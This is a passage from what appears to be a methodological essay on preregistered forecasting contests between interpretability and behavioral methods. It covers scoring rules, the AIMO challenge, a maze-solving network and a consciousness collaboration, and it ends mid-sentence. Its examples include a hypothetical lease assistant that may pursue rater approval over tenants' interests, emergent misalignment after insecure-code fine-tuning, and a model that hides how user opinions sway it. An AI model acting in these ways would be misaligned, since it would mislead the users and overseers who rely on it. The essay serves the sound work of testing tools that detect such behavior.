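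The organizers plan at least three starting baselines: a probe on the model's activations, a classifier that uses the model's confidence while it reasons, and a method that estimates how much the model relies on memorization. Their proposal reports results for the first two on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the highest-ranked models in AIMO. The probe reached up to 58% (±7.5 points) and the confidence classifier up to 69% (±10 points), while guessing would score 50%. The organizers tried several types of classifier and reported the probe's best layer, so selection may explain part of its eight-point lead over guessing. The confidence classifier's 19-point lead would be harder to explain by luck alone.

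The ranking will not show whether interpretability beats behavioral methods, because one entry can combine both kinds of evidence. A program could even ignore the model's internals and instead rewrite the problem in several ways, run the target model on each version and check whether the answer stays the same. This works for every alteration that preserves the answer, because the entrant already knows that the model's original answer is correct. An hour on eight graphics processors may be enough for many such runs. The stated rules appear to allow this, and it is a sensible way to measure robustness, but a win by such a program would not be evidence about the value of reading activations.

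To compare interpretability and behavioral methods, the organizers could run each leading entry once with only internal signals, once with only behavioral signals, and once with both. They could also use the technical reports to sort entries by the evidence they used, but the entries would still differ in many other ways, including the skill of the teams.

Štefánik and colleagues describe the task differently on the competition's website, where entrants pick the robust model from a pair. If each of the 30 problems supplied one pair, the test would have only 30 cases, and the best of twenty random submissions would score about 67% on average. The website also gives an entry deadline of October 25, while the proposal gives October 1 in one place and says in another that the main phase lasts until November 1. The proposal scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026, but a search three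 days later found no published results.

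## Committing to forecasts before the outcome is known

Hiding the test keeps contestants from seeing the answers early, but a side that has made only a vague claim about a model can still usually interpret that claim to fit whatever happened. Preregistration prevents this by having both sides file a dated record of their forecasts and the plan for analyzing them, in public or under seal, before anyone sees the outcomes.

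### Why something inside the network always seems to fit

In hindsight interpretation, an analyst who already knows how a model behaved searches its internals and presents the best match as the cause. A network has so many candidates that the search rarely fails. Suppose a sparse autoencoder provides 10,000 features and the analyst has ten of the model's answers, some of which show an odd behavior. If each feature were on or off at random, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so about ten features would match perfectly by luck. If the analyst also accepted features that are off whenever the behavior appears and on otherwise, there would be about 20. Real features are not random, but many of them follow the topic or style of a text, which can make a match even easier to find.

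Ten new answers would expose nearly all of these lucky matches. Each of the 20 features has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching again, so the chance that any of them does is about 2%. But the analyst has to name the feature and say what it predicts before seeing the new answers, because a new search afterwards would turn up about 20 more lucky matches.

Verbal descriptions leave an analyst even more freedom, because a vague phrase can suggest several different causes. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from tools that read activations, and they report that the tools' many hints were often noisy.

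### Could anyone have guessed the cause?

Researchers often defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses, on the grounds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to prove anything. A tool deserves credit for a hypothesis only if people without the tool would have missed it. In the guessing test mentioned earlier, Karvonen and colleagues checked this using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained before four case studies were published. The models read a description of each behavior and tried to guess the cause that a natural-language autoencoder had suggested. They made ten attempts per behavior, with five guesses in each, and Opus 4.8 judged which guess matched.

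| Behavior | Cause the tool had suggested | Opus 4.1: first guess, first three | Opus 4.5: first guess, first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | 9/10, 10/10 | 3/10, 6/10 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a wrong calculator result | It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem | 10/10, 10/10 | 10/10, 10/10 |
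| Completes a rhyming couplet | It picks a word to end the second line before starting that line | 2/10, 8/10 | 7/10, 10/10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It had memorized the problem with a wrong label | 10/10, 10/10 | 6/10, 10/10 |

The published cause came first in 57 of the 80 samples and among the first three in 74. A forecaster that knew only the behavior could therefore propose these four causes, so the case studies are no evidence that anyone needed the tool to think of them.

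The test does not show that the tool was wrong or useless for choosing between hypotheses. Opus 4.5's first guess about the Russian answers was wrong seven times out of ten, so a tool that picked the right guess from its list would have been useful. Karvonen and colleagues also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their choice of details may have hinted at those causes. The models could not have seen the case studies, but they may have seen earlier work on similar behavior.

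Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could propose a roughly correct hypothesis for almost any unexpected behavior within 10 to 100 guesses. Four cases are too few to establish this. If they are right, choosing between hypotheses is the skill worth improving. They accept that tools can also generate hypotheses in other kinds of work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts or finding the quirk of a fine-tuned model.

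Organizers can build a version of this test into a contest. Before the interpretability side examines the network's internals, a language model reads a description of the behavior and lists 20 possible causes, and the organizers seal the list. If the cause that the interpretability tool later suggests is on the list, the interpretability side gets no credit for discovery, but it can still win by forecasting what follows from that cause. In the calculator example, if the model ignored the wrong result because it had already worked out the answer, it should repeat the calculator's mistakes on sums that are too hard for it to do unaided. If it treats calculators as unreliable, it should ignore the mistakes on hard sums too. Before anyone runs the model on hard sums, both sides can state the probability that it will repeat the mistakes.

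### What a registration contains

The table shows an invented registration for the lease assistant, the model whose goal may be either to help tenants or to please its raters.

| Entry | For the lease assistant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model version | One saved set of weights, with the exact instructions and sampling settings | The developer updates the model between the forecasts and the test |
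| Shift | Conflicting clauses, in a type of lease that neither side has studied | The loser says the test was not the kind of situation it meant |
| Questions | 40 messages; does the answer say yes or no without mentioning the conflict? | Someone adjusts the definition of the act |
| Forecasts | For each message, each side's probability that an answer does this | "Likely" turns out to fit either result |
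| Exclusions | Drop garbled answers; count refusals as "no" | Someone drops awkward cases |
| Primary score | Average squared distance between forecast and outcome | Each side reports the measure on which it won |
| Stopping rule | 30 answers per message and no further runs | Someone keeps running the model until a favorite leads |
| What counts against each side | The interpretability side concedes if its score is no better; the behavioral side concedes if its own is worse by at least 0.03; anything between is undecided | Both sides claim to have won |

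The model version has to include the sampling settings because they can change the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, sampled every target model at a fixed temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and capped their length.

The stopping rule matters because scores fluctuate. Suppose two sides are equally good, and the organizers test for a significant difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as they find one. They will declare a winner about 14% of the time.

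The last row takes the most negotiation, since each side has to say in advance what it would give up. The 0.03 is arbitrary, and a real contest would need a margin large enough to detect with its number of questions. It also helps to state what a loss would refute. If the interpretability side loses, it can always say, perhaps correctly, that its approach was sound but its tool was poor. The registration should therefore name the forecaster, tools and budget to which the conclusion applies.

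### Time stamps, sealed files and separate people

Public forecasts are the easiest to check, but one side may copy the other's. Contestants can avoid this by publishing a fingerprint of their forecasts first and the forecasts later:

1. Each side writes its forecasts in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string.
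3. The organizers post both strings on a site that records the date and that neither side can edit.
4. They run the target model.
5. Each side publishes its file, and anyone can run the same function to check that the string matches.

The random string is necessary because forecasts are easy to guess. A file containing only a whole-number percentage would have 101 possible versions, so an opponent could compute the fingerprint of each and find the match. Organizers should also accept only one file from each side. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who registered all of them could later reveal the correct one.

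A time stamp shows when a file existed, but not what its author knew. Organizers can deal with this by dividing the work among three groups. The first builds or selects the models and writes the questions. The second, made up of the two sides, makes the forecasts and cannot run the model on the test inputs. The third runs the model and grades the answers without seeing the forecasts. A grader who knows that the interpretability side put 95% probability on a firm answer may unintentionally read a borderline answer as firm. Small teams can automate the grading, as CHIVE does, but the people who set up the grader still must not know the forecasts.

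### Forecasts about a maze-solving network

In 2023 a small team studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Before publishing its findings about mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the team asked the public to forecast them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who led the team, promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. He also asked readers not to infer anything from the team's decision to publish, since researchers are less likely to share failures. The team members had also recorded their own predictions throughout the project.

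Some questions were easy to check, such as whether a simple probe halfway through the network could recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Others depended on the team's own judgment. One asked for the probability that "we will conclude" that the network combined two sub-policies, one pursuing cheese and the other pursuing the top-right corner. One reader refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want%". Those who answered gave between 60% and 85%. Readers' probabilities that the network planned toward a single goal ran from 0.5% to 80%, so the answer was not obvious in advance.

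The results didn't clearly answer the question about two sub-policies. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) wrote that the agent's goals were not just a combination of getting cheese and going to the top right. They had expected those two goals and dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, a mistake they noticed late. But they still thought the agent had some kind of top-right goal, so a reader who had answered 85% and one who had answered 15% could both have claimed to be right.

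The team did better with forecasts about measurable factors. It fit a formula on 8,000 random mazes to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, then tested it on 2,000 others. Every maze had a fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated. The formula used four distances and was 83.3% accurate, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse would get the cheese. Peli Grietzer later drafted an analysis that re-examined the four distances, which are correlated with one another.

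| Factor | What the team expected | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese | Greater distance, less cheese | As expected | Weak evidence |
| Walking distance from the fork to the cheese | Greater distance, less cheese | As expected | Strong evidence |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner | Greater distance, less cheese, after watching videos | As expected, and the strongest factor | Strong evidence |
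| Straight-line distance from the fork to the top-right corner | Greater distance, less cheese | The reverse | A statistical artifact |

The first factor mattered most to the team's theory, because an agent that cared only about reward should ignore straight-line distance once walking distance is taken into account. Turner had proposed testing it before the project began, and the result matched the prediction. But this prediction has the weakest support of the three that came true, and anybody who had watched the mouse might have made the other two. Outsiders also cannot tell how confident the team was, because it called the prediction a private speculation and gave no probability with the result.

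The team recorded no forecast for one of its best-known experiments. Channel 55, one of 128 arrays of numbers halfway through the network, has positive values where the cheese is. Turner suspected that moving these values would move the mouse, tried it immediately and found that it often did. A reader then asked why the team called the channel part of the agent's motivation when it could just as well be the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. Both descriptions fit the experiment, and nobody had written down a result that would distinguish them.

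Turner did give dated probabilities for a broader claim. Early in the project, he gave a 60% chance that simple arithmetic on activations could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on March 4, 2023, and raised it to 65% on March 9. After Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration, he claimed credit for the 60% forecast. Readers can check that claim only because he had published his forecasts, and they can also see that he had dropped to 35%. A contest should specify which forecast counts, normally the last one before the deadline.

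A commenter on TurnTrout's original post suggested that forecasters also write down what they would expect if a particular assumption were false. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can explain the error away and keep their favorite assumption. For the lease assistant, the interpretability side might write that when raters reward doubt, firm answers should become rare if its feature tracks raters' approval but stay common if it only tracks confident language. The result would then count against a specific assumption.

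### Ratings when the researchers already know the result

Organizers sometimes want forecasts of a result they already have, such as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. People who have heard this can easily construct a story in which the model learned from the code that it was a malicious assistant, but they find it hard to tell whether they would have expected the result.

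Before publishing, researchers can measure how predictable a result was by giving outsiders a list that mixes it with false results and asking how likely each one is. If the outsiders consider the real result no more likely than the false ones, explanations that make it look obvious are probably products of hindsight. The false results need to be believable, or the real one will stand out. Probabilities are more useful than ratings of surprise on a scale of 1 to 5 because organizers can score them.

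The forecast also has to specify how researchers will measure the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on which judge grades the answers and where it sets the threshold. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways, so a forecast that "the model will become misaligned" could be right about both without predicting what either would do. A registration should name the judge, the threshold and the test prompts, and ask for a separate probability for each kind of misbehavior.

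### Two theories of consciousness and no verdict

In neuroscience, proponents of two rival theories of consciousness have registered predictions against each other on a much larger scale. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find this mainly at the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the design in February 2023, more than two years before the results appeared in *Nature*.

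*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which proponents of both theories helped choose the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analyzed the data. In the study, 256 people looked at faces, objects and letters for between half a second and 1.5 seconds while the researchers measured their brain activity with three methods, one of which used electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

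| | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries what a person sees | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas showed the type of image; its orientation was mostly readable only at the back |
| How activity changes over time | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
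| Which areas work in step | Sustained synchrony within the back of the brain | Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognize images | The registered measure supported neither |

The researchers also tried another measure of synchrony, and the result fitted GNWT and counted against IIT. They labeled this finding exploratory because they had registered a different measure. Without the registration, they could have reported only the second measure, and GNWT would have appeared to win that row.

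Ferrante and colleagues discussed the results in three separate parts, one for the neutral researchers and one for each theory, and declined to give a verdict. IIT's proponents counted the first two predictions as confirmed. They thought the third might have failed because only 12 electrodes lay in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysis had relaxed a registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed it because there were so few electrodes, and reported that the stricter rule gave similar results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that GNWT's proponents have published their own reading of the same data, and draws a lesson more about the measurements than about the theories.

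The registered plan narrowed the dispute that followed. Both sides had agreed that sustained synchrony was a critical prediction for IIT, so the argument was about whether 12 electrodes could have detected it. Ferrante and colleagues also published their departures from the plan. For example, they kept three patients who had fallen slightly short of the registered standard on the viewing task, because such recordings are hard to obtain. A contest should also publish its departures and, where possible, report each result under both the original rule and the changed one.

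The dispute also persists because the experiment tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, which proponents can revise while keeping the core of their theory. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), by a researcher with a small role in another such collaboration, argues that for this reason neither theory could have been roundly refuted. It adds that proponents rarely change their minds, but that onlookers may. The article also describes a simpler commitment, a bet with a fixed deadline and a plain question. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch that science would not have located the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded when the time was up.

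Forecasts about a model's behavior are closer to the bet, because anyone can run the model and count the answers. The theories' proponents had to get from a theory of consciousness to a pattern of electrical activity, and they could blame any step along the way if a prediction failed. The interpretability side also has to get from a feature to a forecast, but it does so before the test and states the forecast as a number. Another round is under way in neuroscience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on mice and non-human primates. Koch and IIT's founder, Giulio Tononi, are among its authors.

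### Room to explore

Some researchers object that registration stifles exploratory work. Much of the maze team's progress came from trying things quickly. Its first idea for editing the network was to record the activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtract the difference while the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The team found channel 55 by flicking through the arrays this edit affected. It would probably have tried fewer things if it had needed to write a plan for each one.

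The objection applies to registering everything, but a contest needs to register only its final test. For two of their three methods, Ferrante and colleagues used about a third of the participants (32 of 97 and 35 of 108) to work out the best analysis. They then added that analysis to the registration as a dated amendment and ran it on the remaining participants. They did not split the electrode data, which were too scarce.

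A contest can have the same two phases. In the open phase, both sides explore the studied models and shifts however they like, without registering anything. They must stay away from the test shift, since tuning on it would spoil the test. Then both sides freeze their methods and file their forecasts, and the organizers open the sealed models and shifts only once. Afterwards anyone may explore the test results, as long as they label their findings as exploratory and test them on new cases before relying on them.

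The maze team's own follow-up shows why the second phase is useful. The team had identified 11 channels that seemed to carry only the position of the cheese. To test this, it replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the hypothesis was right, the mouse's behavior should hardly change when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and should change more when it was not. The probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by 0.88% on average with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with it elsewhere. For 11 other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner thought the numbers were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true, but the team still considered the overall results pretty good evidence for it. If the team had set a minimum difference beforehand, readers could have judged the hypothesis against it.

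Sealing off part of the data leaves less to explore, which is a bigger problem for some contests than for others. Holding back inputs is easy because organizers can always produce more answers from a model they already have. Holding back whole models is harder because each one may need its own training run. A team with only a few models could explore on all of them and seal only the shift. It should then state in its registration that the result applies to those models and may not hold for others.

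## Scoring the forecasts and deciding how many are needed

Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration, so the score that both sides register can change the forecasts they file. Suppose the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 70% is penalized 0.3 if the act happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but would expect only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Both sides would do best to round every forecast to 0% or 100%, which would hide how sure they were.

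### Why honest reporting wins under the Brier and log scores

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score for any other report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the 2007 journal version with completing the characterization of such rules, which McCarthy began in 1956 for questions with finitely many answers.

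The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 if the act happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the act has probability p, and reports q, expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecaster's report, q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster reports honestly. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

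The logarithmic score, or log score, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is −ln q if the act happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). It is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above p, so the minimum is again at q = p. Reporting q instead of p adds

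p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the expected penalty. This is the same quantity that measures how well a question separates two accounts of a model's goal. If the rater-pleasing account of the lease assistant is exactly right, a forecaster who relies on the helping account will pay about 1.15 more per answer on the question about conflicting clauses.

Papers differ in how they scale the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared distances for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and every difference between scores. A registered margin of 0.03 on the scale used here would be 0.06 on theirs, so the registration should state the formula.

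### When the two scores name different winners

Suppose a contest has four questions and the two sides file these forecasts.

| Question | Outcome | Interpretability side | Behavioral side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happens | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Happens | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Doesn't happen | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Mean Brier penalty | | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Mean log penalty | | 1.16 | 0.69 |

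The interpretability side wins narrowly on the Brier score and loses badly on the log score. Its confident mistake on question 4 gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Under the log score, the same mistake gets a penalty of 4.61, while its three good forecasts together get 0.03. A forecast of 100% on question 4 would have made its log penalty infinite.

The log score also penalizes small errors of the same size differently depending on their direction. If an act has a 90% chance, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier penalty, but under the log score the extra penalty for 95% is about twice that for 85%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes this as penalizing overconfidence about the likely outcome and rewarding caution.

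This matters most for rare acts. If the lease assistant reveals another tenant's details in 1% of runs, and one side forecasts 0% and the other 3%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.0001 above the minimum for the first side and 0.0004 above it for the second. The first side is therefore ahead, even though it called the leak impossible. *The problem with the Brier score* criticizes the score for this. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that, if the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero does better on the Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Under the log score, a single leak would give the side that forecast 0% an infinite penalty.

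Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where false reassurance could put lives at risk, as with earthquake alarms, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. So organizers should normally use the log score for questions about rare and harmful acts. The Brier score is a sensible primary measure for everyday behavior, such as a coding mistake or a firm answer about a lease, because one bad forecast can't decide the contest. Organizers can avoid infinite log penalties by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the penalty at 6.9 and leaves honest reporting the best choice within that range.

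With three or more possible answers, the scores can also disagree about forecasts that are far from extreme. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a football example that also applies to the lease assistant. Suppose one side gives 50% to a firm answer, 30% to a mention of the conflict and 20% to a refusal, while the other gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The assistant gives a firm answer. The second side has the better log score because it put more probability on what happened, but the first has the better Brier score because it spread its remaining probability over two wrong answers. MacKay finds it rather unfair to judge forecasters on outcomes that did not occur. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, which is another reason to use them.

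### Prizes and rankings that undo a proper score

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about the score itself. MacKay's mathematics department runs a prediction tournament for football's World Cup. While leading in 2010 with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that the runner-up could not catch him. A forecaster in second or third place has the opposite incentive and will gamble on extreme forecasts. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and avoiding winner-takes-all prizes. Collecting forecasts in advance prevents late adjustments, but a side that believes it is weaker still gains by gambling if only first place counts. Organizers should therefore publish the size of the score difference and base any reward on the score rather than the rank.

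A score can also fail because it depends on the other contestants' forecasts. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, in which each forecaster stakes its probability and wins if it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the average forecaster did. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is proper with two forecasters but not with three or more. Suppose an act has a 30% chance and three forecasters say 40%, 30% and 10%. The 30% forecast is exactly right, but the forecaster who said 40% has about four times the expected winnings because the 10% forecast lowers the average to 27%. A contest among several tools should score each forecast against the outcome alone.

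Meteorologists use the term "skill score" for a forecaster's score divided by a baseline's score on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonest reporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score instead avoids the problem, because the forecaster's reports can't change the baseline's score.

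### Calibration, accuracy and AUROC

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true. Calibration is easy to achieve without any skill. Someone who knows that half of all claims are true can say 50% every time. A good forecaster also has to tell true claims from false ones, and the Brier score combines the two abilities. MacKay shows how to separate them. Put all claims that received the same forecast in one group, and let group k contain N_k of the N claims, with forecast q_k and a share f_k that turn out true. Let f be the share of all claims that are true. Then

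Brier = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − f)² + (1/N) Σ N_k (q_k − f_k)².

The term f(1 − f) is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate. The second term, called resolution, is the improvement from sorting claims into groups with different outcome rates. The third is the penalty for poor calibration.

Suppose a forecaster judges 100 claims, half of which are true. It gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 35 are true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. Its accuracy is 70% and its AUROC is 0.70. Its Brier score is 0.25 (uncertainty) − 0.04 (resolution) + 0.04 (calibration error) = 0.25, the same as if it had always forecast 50%. If it had forecast 70% and 30% instead, its Brier score would have been 0.21, with the same accuracy and AUROC.

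Accuracy records only whether a forecast fell on the correct side of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely has the same expected accuracy whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every probability by ten would leave it unchanged, though events forecast at 9% might then happen 90% of the time.

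Both measures are still useful to organizers. AUROC suits a developer who can examine only the 50 most worrying cases and needs them ranked. It can also reveal knowledge that a badly placed cutoff hides. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-397B to predict its own behavior, it became able to tell when a user's opinion had swayed its verdict on a moral dispute, but it rarely said so. It answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in none where it hadn't. That is about 55% accuracy on a balanced test, which the researchers describe as well below what its AUROC supports. A lower cutoff for "yes" would have revealed more of what it knew.

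CHIVE's forecasters gave probabilities, but its published comparison of interpretability tools uses only accuracy and AUROC. The comparison therefore does not show whether a tool made those probabilities better calibrated, which someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know.

Organizers can correct poor calibration with practice questions. If a side's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time in practice, a simple formula can map 90% to 70% before the side files its final forecasts. Both sides should be able to make this correction, using only shifts they are allowed to study. The correction may fail on the test shift, but a loss for that reason would be fair, because a developer who relied on the same forecasts would also be misled.

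Scores from different contests are not comparable. If half of all claims are true, a constant forecast of the overall rate scores 0.25, but if one in ten is true, it scores 0.09. A score of 0.10 is therefore much better than the constant forecast in the first case and slightly worse in the second. Pooling claims from different target models can also mislead. If some models misbehave often and others rarely, a forecaster who knows only which models those are can get a high AUROC. Calculating AUROC separately for each model and averaging the results removes that advantage.

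### Outcomes that are rates

Many questions are about how often a model will do something, and organizers measure the answer from a batch of, say, 30 runs. If q is the forecast rate and y is the measured rate, they can score the forecast by (q − y)². Scoring the forecast against each of the 30 answers and averaging the penalties instead gives (q − y)² + y(1 − y). The extra term is the same for both sides, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. Forecasters still do best by reporting the rate they actually expect, because sampling noise adds the same expected amount to every forecast's penalty.

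Running the model more often on each question soon stops helping much. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behavior under study and, in one of his examples, triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling can reach.

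A single number can't express some beliefs about a rate. Li and colleagues found that most of their parentheses networks followed one rule almost consistently. A forecaster might therefore think that a new network will answer true to either 20% or 80% of the test strings, with equal probability. Another might be certain of 50%. Both have an average forecast of 50%, so (q − y)² can't distinguish them. Gneiting and Raftery describe a score for entire distributions, the continuous ranked probability score:

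CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. If the measured rate is 80%, the forecaster who expected 20% or 80% gets a penalty of 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the one who was certain of 50% gets 0.30. If it is 50%, the penalties are 0.15 and 0. The question should ask for the rate measured in 30 runs, so that forecasters know to allow for sampling noise.

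### Comparing the two sides question by question

Some questions are hard for everyone. If organizers compute a separate margin of error for each side's average score, the variation in difficulty widens both margins. A paired comparison removes most of that variation. For each question, the organizers subtract the interpretability side's penalty from the behavioral side's, so a positive difference d means that the interpretability side did better. If d has standard deviation s over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. When the two sides' penalties vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference, just as doubling the number of questions would.

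MacKay shows that, for a fixed set of n questions, the standard deviation of the average difference between two Brier scores is at most δ/√n, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sides' forecasts. If δ is 0.2, the standard deviation is at most 0.2/√n. Organizers who want to generalize to new questions should allow for more noise, because one side's advantage also varies between questions. A pilot on the studied models would show how much it varies.

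Luck can outweigh skill in a short contest. MacKay compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is off by ten points, when the true probability is 50%. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of finishing ahead over 100 questions and about a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his own 64-match tournament by 0.002, but he estimates that a convincing win would take a margin of about 0.02, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

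AUROC is not an average of separate scores for each question, so it has no equally simple formula for the difference. Organizers can use a bootstrap instead:

1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Compute both sides' AUROC on the drawn questions and subtract.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

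Each bootstrap resample keeps the comparison paired if it uses the same questions for both sides, as Karvonen and colleagues did for CHIVE. If several questions concern the same thing, the bootstrap should resample them together. CHIVE takes up to four claims from each investigation, so resampling whole investigations would be safer than resampling single claims. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

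Štefánik and colleagues plan to compare the final entries in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge with McNemar's test, which suits yes/no forecasts. It counts only the cases that one entry got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that among 240 cases, one entry alone is right on 30 and its rival alone is right on 18. The first entry is five points more accurate, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time, so the lead is not significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is even weaker than that because the 240 cases come from only 30 problems, so they are not all independent.

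A contest with many comparisons can produce false winners. If organizers test three useless tools with three forecasters each, they run nine tests. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent success or failure is about 37% if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, corrects for comparisons between every pair of models, including those a user might be tempted to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of nine p-values with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

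### Adding one side's forecast to the other's

If the two sides tie, they may have the same information or different information that is equally useful. Suppose the probability that the lease assistant gives a firm answer depends on two independent clues, each present half the time. One is a detail in the tenant's message, which the behavioral side notices. The other shows up only in the activations, which the interpretability side reads. The table gives the true probabilities and what each side would forecast from its own clue.

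| Clue in message | Clue in activations | True probability | Behavioral side | Interpretability side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| No | No | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected Brier penalty | | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The interpretability and behavioral forecasts tie, but their average beats both. Reporting only the tie would have hidden the value of reading the activations.

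An improvement from averaging is weak evidence by itself, though. For any two forecasts q₁ and q₂, the Brier penalty of the average is (q₁ − q₂)²/4 lower than the mean of their penalties. Two equally good forecasters who sometimes disagree will therefore gain from averaging, even if both have only read the transcript and their disagreements are noise. As a control, organizers should average the behavioral forecast with a second behavioral forecast, and credit the interpretability side only with any improvement beyond that control.

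A better test fits a formula to past cases. Let r be the combined forecast, and q_B and q_I the forecasts of the behavioral and interpretability sides. Then

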